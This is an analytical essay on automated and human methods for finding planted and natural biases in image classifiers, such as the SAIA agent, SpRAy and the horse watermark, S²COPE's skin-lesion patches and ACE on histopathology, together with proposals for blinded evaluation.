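*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to run the search. Its agent, SAIA, can retrieve the real images with the highest scores for a class, generate new images, edit existing ones and look up the classifier's score for each. It proposes several explanations, writes code to test them and chooses one. A second copy of the language model then describes ten images that should score high if the explanation is right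 and ten that should score low. If the scores of the two sets of generated images don't differ enough, the agent examines the failures and starts again. It usually finished within two to four rounds.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependences. They did not train these models on biased data. Each one combines a program that detects an object with another that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for an image that contains the object, the model's score is

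$$f(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ (1 - \alpha)\,O(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues call $\alpha$ the multiplier, but they also treat higher values as stronger dependence, which makes sense only if the multiplier is $1-\alpha$. This design largely solves the problem of not knowing what a model depends on, because the researchers build in the dependence instead of hoping that a network learns it. But a short phrase can describe every attribute, so none of the models depends on something without a ready name, such as an oddly shaped smudge.

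SAIA also got considerable help from its instructions, which named the target object, told it to reveal biases and listed four kinds to consider: contextual, demographic, technical and spurious. They gave two examples, a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. The benchmark includes models that depend on the colour white or on beach settings, although for other objects. SAIA therefore had to find out which bias a model had, but not whether it had one. All 130 models were biased, so the test can't show how often SAIA would report a bias in an unbiased classifier.

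With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a language model acting as judge preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three simpler methods in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no preference. That is a modest advantage, and it doesn't show how many of the 130 descriptions were correct. Ten additional models with two attributes each give a clearer picture:

| How the model combines two attributes | SAIA found both | Found one | Found neither |
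|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (wooden bench AND beach) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Needs either (wooden bench OR beach) | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The same agent without the self-checking step never found both. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly on OR because it stops after finding one attribute, but in three of the five cases it found none. A likelier reason is that the attributes can substitute for each other, like the cross and the flashing light on an ambulance. Turning a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one doesn't lower the score, so the wood looks irrelevant. For the bench, SAIA's final answer was traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings.

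The agent's expectations are another source of error. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour less well when the dependence went against a stereotype, as with an apron detector that prefers men. The image generator was also biased towards stereotypes, and almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. When the researchers made half of the image requests return unrelated pictures, SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of trials. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that newer ones have long surpassed, so a current agent would probably do better.

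SAIA tests only how a model behaves, so it can find a bias only if its language model proposes it or detects it in the high-scoring images. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, researchers can also give agents tools such as sparse dictionaries. For example, an agent could test whether a network's activations contain information about gender, then change the activations along the gender direction to see whether the network uses that information. Such an agent could start from a shortlist of directions like DiDAE's and run experiments to find out what each one represents.

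## Do results on planted biases carry over to real ones?

Most of the successes so far involve biases that researchers created, and these tend to be easier to find than biases that arise by themselves:

| | Typical planted bias | Typical natural bias |
|---|---|---|
| Form | a stamp, tag or object with a clear outline | often a texture, tint or posture without an outline |
| Link to the class | all or nearly all images of a class | some images of a class, or merely more common in one class |
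| Relation to the real features | separate from them | often mixed up with them, as hair is with a person |
| What the judges know | which bias to look for | nothing, or a vague suspicion |

A clear outline makes a feature easier for a saliency map to isolate and for an annotator to name, as the comparison between tags and blurred backgrounds showed. A mark on only a fifth of one class can't have a Cramér's V above 0.33, even if it never appears in the other class. Researchers who know the bias get the same list of concepts, but they also know which entry matters and which extra analysis to run, such as the NOT operator in D1.

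Not every planted bias is easy, though. D3, for example, ties a class to the combination of a time and a city name, which few real datasets would do.

Tests on natural biases can't measure what share of a classifier's biases an explanation finds, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can still check the biases it reports by editing images, and work out what share of those reports are right.

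### The watermark on the horses

The best-known natural shortcut comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the image. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

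Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About 20 per cent of the horse photographs had a copyright tag there, and it had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier miss the horse but left the neural network's prediction virtually unchanged. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier classify it as a horse.

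People first saw the tag in individual heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues then built SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis) to search a whole dataset. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class, groups heatmaps with similar layouts and estimates the number of distinct groups. A person then looks at each group. For horses, SpRAy found four groups: a horse and rider, a tag on upright pictures, a tag on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

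SpRAy therefore recovered a bias that its developers already knew about. It split the tagged pictures into two groups because the tag sits in different places on upright and wide pictures. A watermark in a random corner, like the one Hinns and Martens planted, would probably be harder for it to group.

SpRAy revealed a real bias in how a neural network recognised aeroplanes. The network needed square pictures, so the software filled the empty margins by repeating the pixels at the border. On aeroplane photographs this usually produced a smooth blue strip, which the network had learned to use. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this bias.

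SECA could probably have found the horse tag. In a sample of 150 horse pictures and 150 others, annotators would name the tag about 30 times if the maps always highlighted it, which is enough to pass the cut-off of 0.2. The blue strip would be harder to find. An annotator would most likely label it "blue sky", which describes the region well enough but suggests that the network relies on the weather rather than on a software fault.

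A method that finds all the well-known natural shortcuts may still miss many others, because biases that are hard to see or name are less likely to become well known. Researchers know about the horse tag because it was easy to recognise once somebody looked. It is a compact piece of text in a corner, much like the stamps in D1 to D4.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) looked for concepts without giving their system any class names or labels. A vision-language model writes 16 descriptions of each picture. CLIP scores how well each description fits its own picture compared with the other pictures in a batch, and training makes the model favour descriptions like the high-scoring ones. They trained the model on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it unchanged to 29,967 photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive.

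Some benign lesions in this archive have coloured calibration patches beside them. The system produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" without being given any information about the patches. This is good evidence that automatic naming can describe a natural bias. However, the phrases describe the pictures and don't show whether a classifier uses the patches.

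The next step did use knowledge of the bias. Xiang and colleagues ranked the groups of concepts by how well they identified images from the sub-collection with patches, then filtered on the top ten. This flagged 6,463 training images with 95.5 per cent precision and 83.4 per cent recall, or about 6,170 correct flags and 1,230 missed images. An auditor who didn't know about the patches would have had to choose the relevant concepts without this ranking.

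The researchers removed the flagged images and retrained a simple classifier that uses the concepts as its inputs. To test it, they inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patches made the classifier wrong in 74.9 per cent of cases before the filtering and 59.9 per cent afterwards. The classifier had therefore relied on the patches, and removing the flagged images only partly corrected this.

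Even the 15-point improvement has another possible explanation. Nearly all the removed images were benign, so the retrained classifier was trained on a larger share of malignant ones and may have become more likely to classify any image as malignant. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would show how much of the improvement this accounts for, but Xiang and colleagues report no such comparison. Both classifiers also used the same concepts, so the improvement measures the effect of the filtering and doesn't show that an untrained model would have failed to identify the patches.

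In a separate test of the concepts' quality, ten volunteers preferred the trained model's descriptions to the untrained model's about 96 per cent of the time on 39 images. But they were instructed to treat any information about the background as low quality. This worked against finding biases, because many shortcuts are in the background.

### ACE on cancer tissue

Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, tested ACE on microscope images of skin cancer. They planted the biases themselves, but three of the four resemble faults that arise when laboratories collect and prepare tissue:

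| Planted bias | What ACE returned for the biased network |
|---|---|
| Half as many tumour samples in training | 1 concept for cancer, 4 for healthy tissue |
| Each class from a different image collection | 1 concept, with patches from only one collection |
| One type of healthy tissue left out | 1 concept for cancer, 5 for healthy tissue |
| Red square in the corner of cancer images | 4 concepts for cancer, one of them the square |

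The red square is the clearest success, but it is also the most artificial bias. Even there, all four concepts had the maximum TCAV score of 1.0, so the score didn't distinguish the square from the other concepts, and a person had to recognise that it wasn't tissue.

The other results depend more on interpretation. For the first and third biases, Sauter and colleagues inferred a fault because most concepts indicated healthy tissue, whereas pathologists diagnose cancer by looking for signs of it. They concede that the two charts look alike, so ACE did not show which fault was present. For the second, they confirmed the bias by checking where the patches came from. But all the melanomas were in one collection and all the remaining cancers in the other, so any concept found only in melanomas would have come from a single collection, even if it showed a genuine sign of the disease.

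It is also unclear how much the first bias changed the network. The accuracy figures fit a test set of ten images, of which the ordinary network got eight right and the biased one seven, so the drop the researchers call notable would be a difference of one image.

Sauter and colleagues left out a fifth bias, which depended on the position of the tissue, because ACE shows fragments without their location. ACE also surrounds each fragment with grey, and the networks at first classified the outlines of the fragments as a sign of cancer. The researchers had to fix this by training the networks on images with random grey areas, but an auditor usually can't retrain a network to suit the explanation. The researchers themselves judged the concepts, knowing what the biases were, and still found some explanations less intuitive than those for everyday photographs.

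### Long hair in unaltered photographs

On ordinary pedestrian photographs, Balayn and colleagues linked long hair to the prediction "female" (V of 0.48), which suggests that the network relies on hair length. This is plausible because hair length is visible from any angle and differs between men and women in most places. The link between hair length and gender is a typical natural bias because it has exceptions, involves a feature of the person and would often hold outside the dataset. A network that relies on hair length would make most of its mistakes on long-haired men and short-haired women.

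The association between long hair and being classified as female alone doesn't confirm that hair affects the classification. If annotators never named long hair on anyone classified as male, a Cramér's V of 0.48 means they named it on about 56 of the 150 people classified as female. The sample would then contain no long-haired people classified as male, so it couldn't separate the effect of hair from that of clothes or body shape.

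Three further tests could settle the question:

- Collect photographs of men with long and short hair, matched for clothing and viewpoint, and compare how often the network answers "female". Do the same for women.
- Lengthen or shorten the hair in individual photographs and see whether the answer changes. As a check on the editing, redraw the hair at its original length too.
- Train a second network on photographs in which hair length is equally common in both classes, and give both networks the same edited pictures.

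Suppose the network classifies 45 of 100 long-haired men as female, but only 20 of 100 short-haired men. If lengthening the short-haired men's hair in the images raises their count to about 45, and redrawing it at its original length leaves the count at 20, hair length probably explains the gap. If lengthening their hair barely changes the count, the long-haired men probably differ in some other way that the network uses.

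### Can people find a bias they were not told about?

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people who had never seen the dataset to work out what a network relied on. They generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal, built from blocks and distinguished by the position of their legs. Colour and block shape were also correlated with the class, but too weakly to stand out. By changing one property at a time, they confirmed that the network used all three and that background and posture had no consistent effect.

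They registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned 240 participants to three groups. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score. Another saw counterfactuals, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different answer. The third saw unnamed concepts that a program had extracted from the network's activations. Participants then marked each property as relevant or irrelevant. These are the percentages of correct answers from the 192 participants who remained after quality checks:

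| Property | Does the network use it? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall (p = 0.44). They helped people notice the colour bias but also made some think the background mattered, because it shifted slightly in the generated pictures.

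Participants shown concepts did much worse than guessing, which is strange. Marking everything as relevant would have scored 60 per cent. One participant explained that the concepts highlighted the animal and not the background. That should have led people to the right answer about the background, but only 18.6 per cent gave it. The scoring for this group may have been reversed. If so, its average would be 67.8 per cent, still well below the average for the grid.

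The participants' written answers suggest why SECA's statistics could help. Many participants expected every picture to fit a rule, so they rejected colour because they saw blue animals in both classes, and most of them missed the colour bias. A table of counts would have shown them that blue was more common in one class. SECA also names its concepts, and the lack of names was part of the difficulty here. But the questions told participants which five properties to consider, so finding an unexpected bias would be harder.

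Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested saliency maps on 1,150 people, with the prediction task that Fel and colleagues later used for CRAFT. Participants saw explanations only while learning, not while predicting. The measure of usefulness after $K$ training pictures is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without them})}$$

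On the biased classifier of huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM scored 1.34. SmoothGrad and one other method also helped participants significantly, while heatmaps unrelated to the network lowered participants' accuracy slightly, to 58.6 per cent. The network misclassified half the pictures, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animals.

None of the six methods helped with images of red foxes and kit foxes, where the network had no planted bias but made many mistakes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps highlighted similar-looking parts of both animals, so people could see where the network looked but not what it responded to. The explanations that scored best on a common automatic test of fidelity were not the most useful to people.

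Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly give people easier tasks than finding a bias themselves. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 users picked the odd picture out of a group and named concepts, which shows whether a concept is recognisable but not whether it exposes a bias. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told participants beforehand that the models relied on misleading cues, gave snow behind wolves as an example, and added some potentially misleading concepts to one model's list. *DEXTER* (2025) had 100 crowd workers read reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias and rate how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. The unbiased classifier is a useful control, but the workers did not have to find the bias themselves.

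None of these studies gave people a ranked list of named concepts, like SECA's, and asked them whether an unfamiliar network had any bias.

### Blinding the annotators and judges

SECA's main annotators had planted the biases themselves. Someone who knows that the stamps matter is more likely to draw a box around a faintly highlighted date and less likely to draw one around a shoe.

People tend to accept explanations even without such knowledge. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran studies with nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When participants had to pick the correct prediction out of four using only the explanations, they were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

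A blinded version of SECA's test would have annotators from outside the team work on a mix of images, some explained for the biased networks and some for control models. The annotators would still see the stamp on every photograph, but they wouldn't be told which stamps go with which class. The researchers could also add decoys, such as a logo equally common in both classes, to see whether they appear in the explanation anyway.

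One outside annotator would not be enough. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), 20 people explored a collection of images and noted the concepts they saw. About 60 per cent of the concepts were each noted by only one person, and none was noted by all 20. Recovery rates would therefore probably fall, as SECA's crowd study also suggests. Replacing human annotators with software may not solve this, because CLIP's similarity scores did not reliably separate images with a concept from images without it for most of the participants' concepts.

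The people who interpret the lists need blinding too. They should receive one list at a time, without knowing whether the network has a planted bias, and write down any bias they suspect. This would give a false-alarm rate as well as a recovery rate. The test would also need more networks than SECA's four stamped datasets provide. A judge guessing which of two lists came from the biased network would be right on all four pairs one time in 16, but on at least nine of ten pairs only about 1 per cent of the time.

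Under the same procedure, outsiders would name ACE's clusters as well as SECA's regions. Pathologists would see the concepts from Sauter and colleagues' biased and ordinary networks in random order. For S²COPE, someone without the patch labels would choose which concepts to filter on. In every case, the researchers would set the number of clusters, the thresholds and the definition of recovery before seeing any results, as Sixt and colleagues did with their hypotheses.
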